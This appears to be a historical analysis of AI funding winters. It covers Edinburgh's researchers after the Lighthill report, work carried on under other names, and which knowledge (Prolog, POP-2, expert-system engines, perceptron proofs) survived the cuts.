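Counts of AI activity also depend on what people call AI. DARPA classed its 1970s speech-recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not call its own speech group's work AI. When DARPA stopped funding its programme and IBM carried on, research labelled "AI" fell by more than speech research did.

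*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a much larger example. The Semantic Web, proposed in a 2001 article, was a plan to label information on the web so that programs could interpret it and draw conclusions from it. Software agents would then use the labels to do tasks for people, such as scheduling meetings or making purchases. This was symbolic AI, built on explicit facts and logical rules, but ACM's official classification of computing files it under information systems. Ora Lassila, a co-author of the 2001 article, has suggested that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation.

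Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen published illustrations of AI's ups and downs and put them all on one scale, from −10 for the coldest point to +10 for the hottest. The illustrations generally showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents. Searches on Google Scholar for the phrase "software agents" gave a very different picture:

| Years of publication | Results for "software agents" |
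|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 39 |
| 1990–1994 | 463 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,300 |

Google Scholar results rose nearly fourteenfold between the early and late 1990s, while attendance at AI conferences fell to its lowest point. The numbers are rough because Google Scholar includes duplicates and papers that mention a search phrase only in passing, and covers some periods and languages better than others. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen call their figures indicative. Their separate year-by-year count peaks at about 5,230 around 2005 and then declines only slightly, which would put the total for 2005 to 2009 well above the 16,700 in the table.

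Search engine errors alone can't explain a rise from 463 to more than 6,000. But part of the rise reflects the arrival of the web, which gave researchers a new use for agents, and some of these papers had little to do with AI. The peak years also fall after the conventional end of the second winter, so they are mainly evidence against a two-decade slump. Even so, a good deal of research probably continued after 1987 without the AI label.

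### Cuts that followed disappointment

Even if the size of the fall were known exactly, it would still be hard to say how much of it the cuts caused, because funders often cut work they already thought was going badly, a problem statisticians call selection.

Comparing a field's output before and after a funding cut can overstate the effect of the cut if the field was already slowing. Suppose a field produces 100 useful results a year but is running out of ideas, so that even with full funding it would soon produce 70. Its funder cuts the budget, and it produces 50. The cut reduced output by 20 results a year, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of 50 to it.

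Some of the ideas really did have limits. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, set out the mathematics, starting with the simplest neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose the network has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and should answer yes only when exactly one of them is on. The weights then have to meet four conditions:

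- Neither input on: *b* < 0
- Only the first on: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- Only the second on: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- Both on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Subtracting *b* from both sides gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*, and −*b* is positive because *b* is negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Extra money for training that network would therefore have been wasted.

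But a network with another layer of units can do the task easily. The hard part is then finding the right weights. A 1992 theorem shows that, even for a network with two units in its middle layer, this is one of a class of problems for which nobody knew a method that was fast in every case. The theorem covers the worst case, and researchers went on to train far larger networks. A proof that a method has limits is therefore a poor guide to how much progress it had left. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that the theorems did not by themselves cause the winters.

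Funders could also misjudge the work they cut. DARPA's managers thought the speech programme had missed its targets, but according to the National Research Council, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came close to meeting them and may have exceeded them. The agency and the researchers had not fully agreed at the start how to run the tests. If HARPY passed, DARPA stopped a programme that was working, which makes the episode more like a deliberate pause than most of the cuts.

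When Congress changed the rules on American military research, it was not judging AI, so this change is the closest example of a funding cut made for reasons unrelated to the field's merits. However, the largest university groups kept most of their DARPA money, so there is little effect to measure.

### People and ideas that crossed borders

Comparing Britain with the United States understates what Britain would have lost if research had stopped everywhere at once, as it would under a worldwide pause. AI researchers shared almost everything through journals, conferences and jobs abroad, so a country that cut its funding could keep learning from countries that had not. British groups, for example, could read American papers throughout the 1970s.

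Countries also affected one another's research indirectly, so none of them is an isolated case. Edinburgh Prolog, by Howe's account, strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. Fear of that project helped bring new funding for AI in Britain and the United States. Work that continued in Britain during its leanest decade thus helped indirectly to restore funding there.

### Too few cases, and only a survivor

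AI has had only two winters, or three counting the American cut to machine translation after 1966. Only one of them was a broad slump if Haigh is right about the 1970s. Even if research recovered from losing its funding only half the time, two cases would both recover a quarter of the time. AI's two recoveries are therefore weak evidence that halted research usually recovers.

People study AI's winters because AI recovered, and this survivorship bias further weakens the winters as evidence. A fair sample would include fields that lost their support and never got it back, but fewer people write histories of those. Cybernetics, which sought common principles of control in animals and machines, is an obvious candidate. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that it fizzled out as a unifying discipline, and that artificial life, the attempt to study lifelike processes in software, did the same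 decades later. Parts of both survived under other names. Someone who had studied only these two fields would be much more pessimistic about restarting research.

Whether AI has recovered depends partly on what people call AI. The term has come to mean mainly neural networks only in recent years. If their developers had kept calling the subject machine learning, people might now describe AI as a field that boomed in the 1980s and never really came back.

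### The comparisons that remain

The British and American cases are consistent with the idea that research falls further when one body controls the money. British AI depended heavily on one research council, and confidence in the field stayed low for about a decade after that council turned against core AI research. American AI had several funders and kept growing when the largest tightened its rules. But the American field was also far bigger, and the new rules were not a verdict on AI, so the comparison cannot show how much the number of funders mattered.

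South Korea is the best evidence that the state of the technology did not make the second winter inevitable. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, counted Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" and found steady growth through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Government and industry funded the research. The military regime that had taken power in 1980 was promoting computers across the country, and a growing democracy movement wanted technology that ordinary people could use, at a time when most people had to learn some English to use a computer.

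A group of researchers tried to build machines that could read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into compact characters, many of which look very similar. Existing methods struggled to tell them apart, so some of the researchers turned to neural networks. In 1994 they hosted an international conference on the subject with 300 papers and speakers from twenty countries.

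They had also learned from the American experience. Kim Jin-Hyung, who chaired the country's first AI association, warned members in 1986 about failures that came from "expecting too many achievements without sufficient investment". The association ran workshops and public lectures to reduce the hype.

Several things weaken the comparison. The keyword "brain" also picks up work in medicine and psychology, and Korean publishing may have been growing in general. Korea had only begun to produce computers in the early 1980s, so AI research could grow quickly from almost nothing. Korean research also drew on people whom American universities had trained before the crash. Kim had a doctorate from UCLA and four years' experience at an American company's research centre, and three other officers of the association had also come home from America in 1985. Still, the same technology was available in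 both countries, and research grew in the one where funders had a use for it.

The last usable comparison is between symbolic AI and neural networks, because the country, the period and the available computers were roughly the same for both. Neural networks had already had their own winter. Haigh found, in Communications of the ACM, that Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. But the conference now called NeurIPS, which became the main meeting for neural network research, began in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed. By 1995 a leading new AI textbook gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. In 2019, according to the AI Index, NeurIPS drew 13,500 people, while IJCAI, once one of the two dominant AI meetings, drew 3,015.

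Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, and for much of that time Semantic Web researchers published heavily in the symbolic tradition. Neural networks also gained more from cheaper computing and larger collections of data. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which ideas could be developed further than about how losing funding affects research, and it does not prove that only one approach withstood the winter.

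## Where the researchers went

Restored funding achieves little unless people who know the subject are still available to use it. Edinburgh offers the best evidence of what became of such people after a cut. In the 1960s it was one of the world's few centres of AI research, Lighthill's criticism of robot-building affected it heavily, and several people who worked there have since described how they came to leave or stay.

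Head counts probably exaggerate how many AI researchers Edinburgh lost. Richard Gregory, one of the founders of the university's original AI department, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that it had 60 academics. The department that succeeded it had four academic staff by 1979. But Gregory was speaking from memory and probably counted everyone who did research, including people on short grants, while the later figure seems to cover only permanent university posts. Other parts of the university also employed AI researchers by then. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to computer science in 1979, so the AI department may have had six academic staff until shortly before the count of four.

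### The quarrel and the cut

Gregory resigned in 1970 and went to Bristol, two years before Lighthill finished his report. The senior staff had disagreed from the start about what AI was for. Donald Michie wanted principles for designing intelligent robots, while Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins wanted to understand how minds work. According to the Royal Society, they also argued over who should do the department's administration, and competition for computer equipment worsened the conflict.

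The university responded by turning the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, in which each research group became a department under a steering committee. Howe, who took over Gregory's group, writes that this did not calm things down. In his account, the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had learned of the discord. If that is right, the quarrel helped to cause the cut, and nobody can cleanly separate the later departures caused by the quarrel from those caused by the cut.

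In 1974 a university committee chaired by Norman Feather recommended keeping AI research at Edinburgh but closing the School. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced it. Bernard Meltzer, who had built up the university's work on automated reasoning, headed the new department until he retired in 1977. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins chose to leave for Sussex.

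Longuet-Higgins more likely left because of the quarrel than because of Lighthill's report. Lighthill had approved of using computers to model psychological processes, as Longuet-Higgins did, so the report threatened his work much less than Michie's. Michie had more reason to leave, but he stayed at Edinburgh for years and then co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983.

In 1979 Burstall and Plotkin, who had been studying the theory of computation in the AI department, joined a computer science group that worked on the same subject. With their move, the AI department lost a third of its academic staff, if it did have six, but both men stayed at the university. In 1987 they and Robin Milner formed the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science, according to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*.

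### Was there an exodus?

Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, describes a "mass exodus" of trained researchers forced out when funding collapsed, and says most of them found positions overseas. He argues that the most gifted tend to leave first because they get offers most easily, so a count of those who left understates the loss.

He was not a neutral witness, because the project that ended in February 1973 was his own. Its robot, Freddy, could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. He gives no head count and instead refers readers to James Fleck's 1982 history of British AI.

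A rough check is possible with the names in Williams, Galanos and Yang, in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, which lists nine members of the Freddy team and six of Meltzer's reasoning group. Of these fifteen people:

- Six were still at Edinburgh in the late 1970s: Pat Ambler, Alan Bundy, Rod Burstall, Donald Michie, Gordon Plotkin and Robin Popplestone.
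- Three went to the United States: Robert Boyer, J Strother Moore and Chris Brown.
- Robert Kowalski moved to London.
- Stephen Salter, who had helped to build Freddy, became famous for his work on wave power.
- Harry Barrow, Gregan Crawford, Patrick Hayes and Ken Turner are harder to trace. Popplestone's recollections in *The Versatile Assembly Program* place Barrow at Aberdeen later on, but he may have worked abroad in between.

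Even if all four hard cases went overseas, that would make only seven of fifteen, so Michie's "most" looks too strong for this group. But the group includes only people historians chose to name, and Michie was writing particularly about the young. He could still be right about junior researchers on expiring grants, who had the least secure jobs and were the least likely to appear in histories.

Robot research continued at Edinburgh after Michie's project ended. Ambler (2009) recalls in *Robot memories* that Freddy stayed in service until 1980, when a commercial robot arm replaced it. Until then, Ambler and Popplestone used it to develop RAPT, a language for programming assembly robots. The programmer described how the parts should fit together, such as a hole lining up with a peg, and the computer worked out where the robot's hands had to go. The programs ran on a DEC-10, which the university's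 computing centre operated for the research council. The machine was from the same family as the American computer Edinburgh had wanted before the report.

Ten years after the cut, Popplestone was still leading the robotics group (Bundy, 1983, *Edinburgh AI Dept*), and the council, by then renamed the SERC, was paying for RAPT. Research on planning, in which programs work out sequences of actions, was less continuous. Bundy calls Edinburgh a leading international centre for planning in the mid-1970s and then says that new work had "recently begun", which suggests that the research had lapsed for several years.

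### Departures that might have happened anyway

Some of Edinburgh's best-known departures look like ordinary career moves. Moore was an American who had come to Edinburgh after a degree at MIT. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of J Strother Moore* (2018), he recalls that Danny Bobrow, an American visitor on sabbatical, urged him to apply to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. This was in about 1972, before Lighthill's report came out, and Bobrow was going to Xerox himself and more or less recruiting for it.

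Boyer and Moore began writing programs that prove theorems while they were both at Edinburgh, and they kept publishing together after they left, so Britain lost an excellent partnership but the field did not. By his own account, Moore joined Xerox in 1973, moved to SRI in 1976 and became an associate professor at the University of Texas in 1981. He and Boyer are both named on a 1979 SRI manual, *A Theorem-Prover for Recursive Functions*. By January 1983 both men were in Texas, where they wrote *Proof-Checking, Theorem-Proving, and Program Verification*.

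Kowalski, another American, left in 1975 because a job came up. The head of computing at Imperial College London was writing to people to find candidates, and Burstall suggested him. Some people at Imperial objected that he had few credentials in computer science, but he got the post. In Archives of IT's *Bob Kowalski* (2020), he calls these "very legitimate objections". He describes the move as "just one of those things". But he had lived on research grants since finishing his doctorate in 1970, so a permanent post must have been attractive, and the cuts can only have made it more so.

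Changes in intellectual fashion also led researchers to doubt their work. Kowalski and Hayes had written about a hundred pages of a book on automated reasoning when researchers at MIT began attacking the whole approach, around 1969. Hayes visited Stanford, learned more about the MIT work and came back wanting to abandon the book as worthless. The two then spent about two years, mostly separately, trying to reconcile the rival approaches. If Hayes had changed fields in 1973, the timing would have suggested that he left because of the Lighthill report, even if his earlier doubts were the reason.

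### Companies and laboratories after 1987

Nobody seems to have followed the staff of the failed AI companies as closely as Edinburgh's historians followed their colleagues. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that investors stopped backing AI startups as sales slumped, and that some development groups inside larger companies carried on under other names, but he gives no figures for either. Knowledge engineers were mainly skilled at turning a specialist's habits into rules, a skill companies could still use in ordinary business software. Rule-based automation also became central to the new field of network security.

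Speech researchers offer a more encouraging example. Former members of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon teams produced Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which by the end of the 1990s could turn continuous speech into usable text on a home computer. The expertise evidently outlasted DARPA's speech programme by about two decades, partly because a company and a university gave researchers somewhere to work. It is unclear how many of the original team were still involved.

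Money explains only part of the movement in this period. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, completed an Edinburgh doctorate under Longuet-Higgins in 1977, in the middle of Britain's lean decade for AI funding, and went on to a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon. He soon left for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The US government's enthusiasm for computing research therefore contributed to his departure.

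Many of the people behind that revival had never belonged to mainstream AI, so a census of AI departments in 1990 would have missed many of the researchers who mattered most twenty years later. David Rumelhart, who worked with Hinton on training neural networks, was in a psychology department. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on neural networks at Bell Labs, had trained in engineering as well as computer science. At Manchester University, where Haigh co-wrote a profile of the AI group as a student in 1994, the neural network specialists came from electrical engineering and physics.

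AI in the 2010s relied heavily on people from neighbouring subjects, who had kept their jobs because their departments did not depend on AI's reputation. This suggests that a halted field can restart with people from outside it, not only with those who stayed.

### Working under another name

Relabelling works because grant committees and managers judge a project partly by its name. Someone who writes rules for diagnosing machine faults can call the program an expert system one year and a maintenance tool the next without changing the code.

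The best-documented British case is the term "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", or IKBS, which the Alvey Programme used in the 1980s. Michie says officials and their academic advisers were so sensitive to Lighthill's verdict that they carefully avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and coined a new one. Howe instead says people used "knowledge-based systems" for work that combined AI methods with those of computer science and engineering, often to build practical products. Both accounts could be true, because a practical-sounding term is useful to an official who wants to fund AI quietly.

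Edinburgh's AI department kept its name but used the new label, intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), where it helped. In his 1983 description, Bundy wrote that much of the department's work used techniques "often referred to as" IKBS, giving robotics, natural language and planning as examples. Lighthill had particularly criticized basic research into robots and language, so the new label covered some of the work he had wanted to stop.

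Michie complains that machine learning, by contrast, was difficult to pass off as IKBS, and that individuals and companies could rescue only part of it without government money. He had an interest here too, since by 1990 he was promoting systems that learned their rules from examples of experts' decisions. But the general point is sound. A new name protects whatever work it can plausibly describe, and researchers will drift towards that work even if they never intended to change direction.

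Boyer and Moore's work on theorem proving shows how gradually researchers can drift away from AI. A program that proves theorems can also prove that another program, or a chip design, does what its makers intended. Moore worked in units called the Computer Science Laboratory at both Xerox and SRI, and in 1987 he co-founded a company called Computational Logic. In the 1990s he and two colleagues proved that the core of an AMD processor's division procedure was correct. But the American AI association made him a fellow in 1991, so AI researchers still considered him part of their field.

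At Edinburgh, however, the alternative names do not seem to have been disguises. Longuet-Higgins founded the School of Epistemics, an interdisciplinary group for people interested in the mind, in 1969, four years before Lighthill's report came out. It became the Centre for Cognitive Science in 1985. In 1998, the university merged its Department of Artificial Intelligence with cognitive science and computer science under the name "informatics". According to Williams, Milner's vision of a science of information broader than computer science inspired the merger.

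Neural network specialists preferred the name "machine learning", but it was at most partly a way to avoid the AI label. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh discusses, has found that many people, often in engineering schools, already called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s. Counting all of them as AI researchers avoiding the label would exaggerate how much of the field survived by changing its name.

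### The students who never came

The shortage of grants after 1987 mainly affected doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, though Haigh does not estimate how many openings disappeared. The damage from such a shortage takes years to show. Suppose a country's laboratories admit 100 doctoral students a year, each of whom needs six years to finish, and a five-year funding cut halves the intake. If the students already enrolled can complete their degrees, the laboratories will still produce 100 graduates a year during the cut and for one year after it. Output then drops to 50 a year for five years. A government that tracked only the number of graduates would not notice the problem until after it had restored the budget, too late to recover the missing 250.

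Kowalski's case shows how easily a field can lose someone at this stage. He had never wanted to do computer science, and after his doctorate in 1970 he meant to leave it as soon as possible. He applied for several jobs elsewhere in Britain and nearly got one in the mathematics department at Essex. When he got none of them, Meltzer kept him on under a research grant and let him spend about half his time on his own ideas. A visit to Marseille in 1971 brought those ideas together with his doctoral work and led to logic programming, the approach behind the language Prolog.

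All this happened before the cuts. If Kowalski had finished in 1974 and Meltzer had had no grant to offer, Kowalski would probably have become a mathematics lecturer or left universities altogether, and no history of AI would list him among its losses. People who never entered the field may be the most serious loss, but the evidence about them is poor because histories leave them out and nobody interviews people about the fields they didn't join.

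### Who could come back

| What happened | Known cases | Could a restart reverse it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved abroad | Boyer, Moore, Brown | Sometimes, at a price | Good for individuals; no totals |
| Moved to a nearby field | Burstall and Plotkin | Usually | Good: dated moves and later work |
| Stayed under another name | IKBS researchers; company groups selling business logic | Easily | Good for Edinburgh, thin for companies |
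| Left research | No clear case among the fifteen | Rarely, after several years | Very poor |
| Never entered | Unknown by definition | No; someone else has to train | Indirect |

Researchers who merely renamed their work need only permission to change the name back. Those who moved to a nearby field need a reason to return, such as a grant or an interesting problem, but they have kept their general skills and may still work in the same building. The longer they stay away, the more likely their best students are to belong to the new field.

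Researchers who emigrate are harder to get back because their new employers want to keep them. Moore changed jobs in 1976 and again in 1981, and a British university with money might have drawn him back either time. By 1983, when British funding returned, he was settled in Texas with Boyer. In such cases the delay may have harmed Britain more than the cut did, because people move often early in their careers and then stop.

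The Edinburgh record has the least information about people who left research. Salter left robotics, but he is easy to trace because he kept doing research and later became famous. A programmer who went from Freddy to a bank would have stopped publishing and dropped out of the histories. The same was probably true of many people at the expert-systems companies, who far outnumbered Edinburgh's robot builders. Some would have been glad to return after a year or two, but after ten years, with rusty skills and a better salary elsewhere, most would have been as hard to recruit as people who had never worked in AI.

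## Which knowledge survived and which had to be rebuilt

Students who came to AI after a funding cut could learn only what someone had kept. Some knowledge was in papers, textbooks, programs or machines, and some was only in a team's working habits. Machines became obsolete fastest. Programs lasted as long as someone moved them to new computers. Papers lasted longest, but they helped only people who knew to look for them.

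### Freddy II and the language that followed it

By 1973 Edinburgh's Freddy II could build a toy car or ship from a heap of wooden parts. Robin Popplestone describes the procedure in *The Versatile Assembly Program*. A wide-angle camera located the parts, and a second camera viewed each cluster from directly above. If the program recognised a part, the robot moved it to a clear area. The program treated everything else as a heap, which the robot could break up by pulling at a piece that stuck out, grabbing the whole heap, or pushing through it. Once it had found all the parts, the robot put them together, using a force sensor to guide the insertions.

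Teaching the Freddy robot to assemble a toy took longer than the assembly itself. *A Versatile Computer Controlled Assembly System* (Ambler, Barrow and colleagues, 1973) gives about two hours for showing the robot half a dozen new parts, another four for programming the assembly, and then an hour or two for building each toy. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about sixteen hours for the car and the ship together, and attributes this to the robot's slow movements. The longer figure may include the teaching, since six hours of teaching and two of building for each toy add up to sixteen. According to National Museums Scotland, after the team taught Freddy to put scattered pieces into a box, it tried to tidy away the box as well.

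Very little of the knowledge survived in Freddy itself. The robot went to a museum after 1980, and people can't learn how to program it by looking at it. Eric Lucey's film of the 1973 demonstration can still be watched. He filmed Freddy again in 1980, but Ambler had not found her copy of that film when she wrote her recollections in 2009.

The team did keep its understanding of why the programming had been so slow. They had specified every movement as a list of positions for the robot's hand, which was tedious and had to be redone for each new toy. In their later language, RAPT, programmers instead described how the parts fitted together. The first version turned these descriptions into equations and solved them, and a later one reasoned about the geometry directly. Yin Baolin then added vision. The centre of a camera's lens and two points along an edge in the picture define a plane, and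 the real edge must lie in that plane. RAPT could use this constraint like any other geometrical relation.

In the mid-1980s the group tried to make RAPT allow for small errors in the size of parts and in the robot's movements. The attempt failed because the computation required exploded, a problem Lighthill had warned about in general terms. Commercial assembly robots went on using lists of positions long afterwards, so RAPT's ideas were little used outside the laboratory. The ideas survived the cut because Ambler and Popplestone stayed in Edinburgh and kept working on them. Without that team, a successor would have had to start almost from scratch. The University of Edinburgh's account calls Freddy's task "fairly complex and ambitious" even with modern tools.

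### POP-2 and Prolog

Software did better than the robot. The team wrote nearly all of Freddy's programs in POP-2, a language Popplestone and Rod Burstall designed at Edinburgh in the late 1960s. An obituary of Popplestone in The Scotsman (2004) said the robot would never have happened without POP-2. Popplestone also credits the language with supporting Boyer and Moore's early experiments and Michie's "memoisation", in which a program stores answers to avoid computing them again. Programmers now use memoisation in many languages.

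In 1969 Michie and Howe set up Conversational Software Ltd to sell POP-2. The company failed because development cost more than the market would pay. But Howe writes that its systems supported work in British industry and universities for a decade or more, long after it had stopped trading. The language also outlived its first computer, an Elliott 4130. Sussex University developed a descendant called Pop-11, and according to Poplog's *The Pop-family of Programming Languages*, today's Pop-11 programmers can read POP-2.

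Prolog is based on a restricted version of SL-resolution, a proof method that Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner published in 1971. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Bill's parent and Bill is Carol's parent, and the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. When a user asks for Carol's grandparent, Prolog replaces the question with the rule's two conditions. It matches the first condition to the fact about Ann and Bill, then checks whether Bill is Carol's parent. He is, so the answer is Ann. If that check had failed, Prolog would have gone back and tried another match. The programmer supplies only the facts and rules, and the proof method searches for the answer.

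The 1971 paper would have preserved this idea anyway, but probably as a curiosity. David Warren made it practical by producing, with two colleagues, a compiler that translates Prolog into a computer's own instructions. They described it in 1977, in the middle of Britain's lean decade. Williams and colleagues credit this robust version with making Prolog's widespread use possible. The compiler ran on the DECsystem-10, from the family of computers most American AI researchers used, so people abroad could run Edinburgh's work as well as read about it. At Edinburgh, Alan Bundy's group used Prolog for MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems stated in English and was the largest Prolog program of its time.

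Prolog was much better suited than robotics to a decade with little funding. Writing a compiler takes a few clever people and time on a computer, and copying it costs almost nothing. This helps explain how a poorly funded department could influence Japan's Fifth Generation project, as Howe says it did.

Edinburgh's researchers also put more of what they knew into teaching. They had no existing undergraduate courses to copy, so they based their syllabuses on their own research. In 1978 they published a textbook based on their teaching material, from one of the first undergraduate AI courses in the world. In this respect, the AI winter may have made the knowledge more likely to survive.

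### Expert systems after the companies had gone

Every expert system had a knowledge base, which held the rules for one task, and an inference engine, which chose the rules to apply. The engines survived. XCON, the system that configured Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, used an engine called OPS5, which starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules match them. A company called Inference based its product ART on OPS5, and ART influenced CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Senator adds that Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. Large companies already kept their records in databases, so rules were more useful there than in a separate AI system.

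None of the best-known vendors lasted as long as the techniques they sold. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp, which had converted its main tool to run on ordinary PCs, sold its assets in 2019. All four had sold "shells", inference engines without rules, while customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their line of business.

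Expert systems also stayed in use for longer than research trends suggest. Senator counted words in the titles of papers at two American conferences. From 1989, the term "expert system" no longer appeared in titles at the main research conference. But at its sister conference, which until 1997 accepted only systems already in use, "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989 and four of 18 in 1996, or about a fifth both times. The yearly numbers are small and vary widely, but they suggest that not everyone had abandoned the technology.

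Some techniques survived only in part. Case-based reasoning, which became popular around 1990, was meant to find a similar past problem and adapt its solution to the new one. Many applications found similar problems but didn't adapt their solutions.

Knowledge of planning software survived because a working team kept using it. In 1983 Howe launched the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute at Edinburgh to help companies use the department's methods. Planning and scheduling were among its main subjects. Over its first ten years, which included the worst of the second winter, the institute employed about twenty technical staff and broke even.

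The rules in expert systems are the knowledge most likely to have been lost. Collecting and writing them down was the main cost of an expert system, so a company that dropped its system gave up the expensive part. The cheaper part was still available from any database supplier. Nobody seems to have recorded how many knowledge bases disappeared this way. Many would have gone out of date anyway. XCON's rules, for example, were useless once Digital stopped selling the computers they described. Rules about ore deposits or blood infections should have kept their value longer. But a rule does not record why the specialist wanted it, so an engineer who found the file ten years later might not know which rules were safe to change.

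### What one layer of weights cannot do

Researchers abandoned neural networks much more thoroughly than expert systems, but later returned to neural networks. The best-known objection was that the simplest network cannot compute exclusive-or, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or. On a graph, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit can only draw a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the "no" corners.

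Adding one hidden unit solves the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Both inputs connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit fires if its total input is above 0.5. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, so the output unit fires only when exactly one input is on.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
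|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Off | 0 | Off |
| First on | Off | 1 | On |
| Second on | Off | 1 | On |
| Both on | On | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Off |

Researchers knew this years before the famous 1969 book on the subject. Olazaran's 1991 thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which draws on interviews with people from both sides of the dispute, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer and recommended adding more. A person can work out the weights in the table by hand, but nobody had a reliable rule that let a network learn a hidden unit's weights from examples.

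### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons had units between the camera and the output, but the connections into these units were fixed, and only the weights after them could change. In the Mark I, each of these units could take signals from at most 40 of the camera's 400 pixels. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked what such a machine could compute if every unit received signals from only a small part of the picture.

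One of Minsky and Papert's test problems was parity, deciding whether the number of lit pixels is odd or even. (With only two pixels, parity is the same as exclusive-or.) They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one unit connects to every pixel, however large the picture. Perceptrons were supposed to work by combining many small, local observations, which is impossible for parity.

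They also studied connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. Their argument is easiest to follow with a figure made of three long parallel lines and a short bar at each end. Each bar joins the middle line to either the top or bottom line. If both bars join it to the same line, the remaining line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If they join it to different lines, the whole figure is connected.

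Suppose that no unit can see both ends. Flipping one bar then changes the perceptron's total by the same amount, whatever the other bar is doing. Call the total *t* when both bars point up, and let flipping the left bar add *p* and flipping the right bar add *q*. If a positive total means "connected", the perceptron needs:

- Both up: *t* < 0
- Left bar flipped: *t* + *p* > 0
- Right bar flipped: *t* + *q* > 0
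- Both flipped: *t* + *p* + *q* < 0

No numbers can meet all four conditions, for the same reason that none could for exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could answer the question with very little memory.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots. That was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human sight, but a weak defence of it as a useful machine. Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group's networks were already more complicated.

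Widrow's point had merit, because Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important problem.

### Whether the book caused the halt

According to Olazaran's interviews, two of the three main American perceptron groups had stopped by about 1966, three years before Minsky and Papert published their book of proofs. These dates don't fit the usual story, which Senator repeats, that researchers largely gave up perceptrons when the proofs came out.

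Widrow's group stopped because it could not train more than one layer. Widrow remembered it roughly as "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." The SRI group ran into the same problem while its research money was running out and newer symbolic work on computer vision looked more promising, so it turned to robots and built Shakey. Only Rosenblatt kept going. He worked on Tobermory, a planned perceptron that would see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

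Rosenblatt had trouble getting money even before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, recalled that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never attracted funding on ARPA's scale, and Denicoff was certain that this was already clear well before 1969.

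Minsky and Papert may still have been partly responsible for the crisis in neural network research. Many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Olazaran thinks the arguments contributed to the crisis before they were published. His interviews also date from 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and people who had left the field had good reason to deny that a book had scared them off.

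Olazaran holds that a theory's technical superiority is the result of winning a scientific controversy and so cannot explain the victory. In a 1996 article, he argues that the official version of events, in which the proofs showed that neural networks had no future, came out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimise it. He is persuasive about the official version, since the proofs did not justify it and symbolic researchers gained from it. But his own interviews also contain a technical reason for the halt, which is that at least two capable groups tried to train networks with several layers and failed. I think this is enough to explain why Widrow left, without a theory of rhetoric.

 

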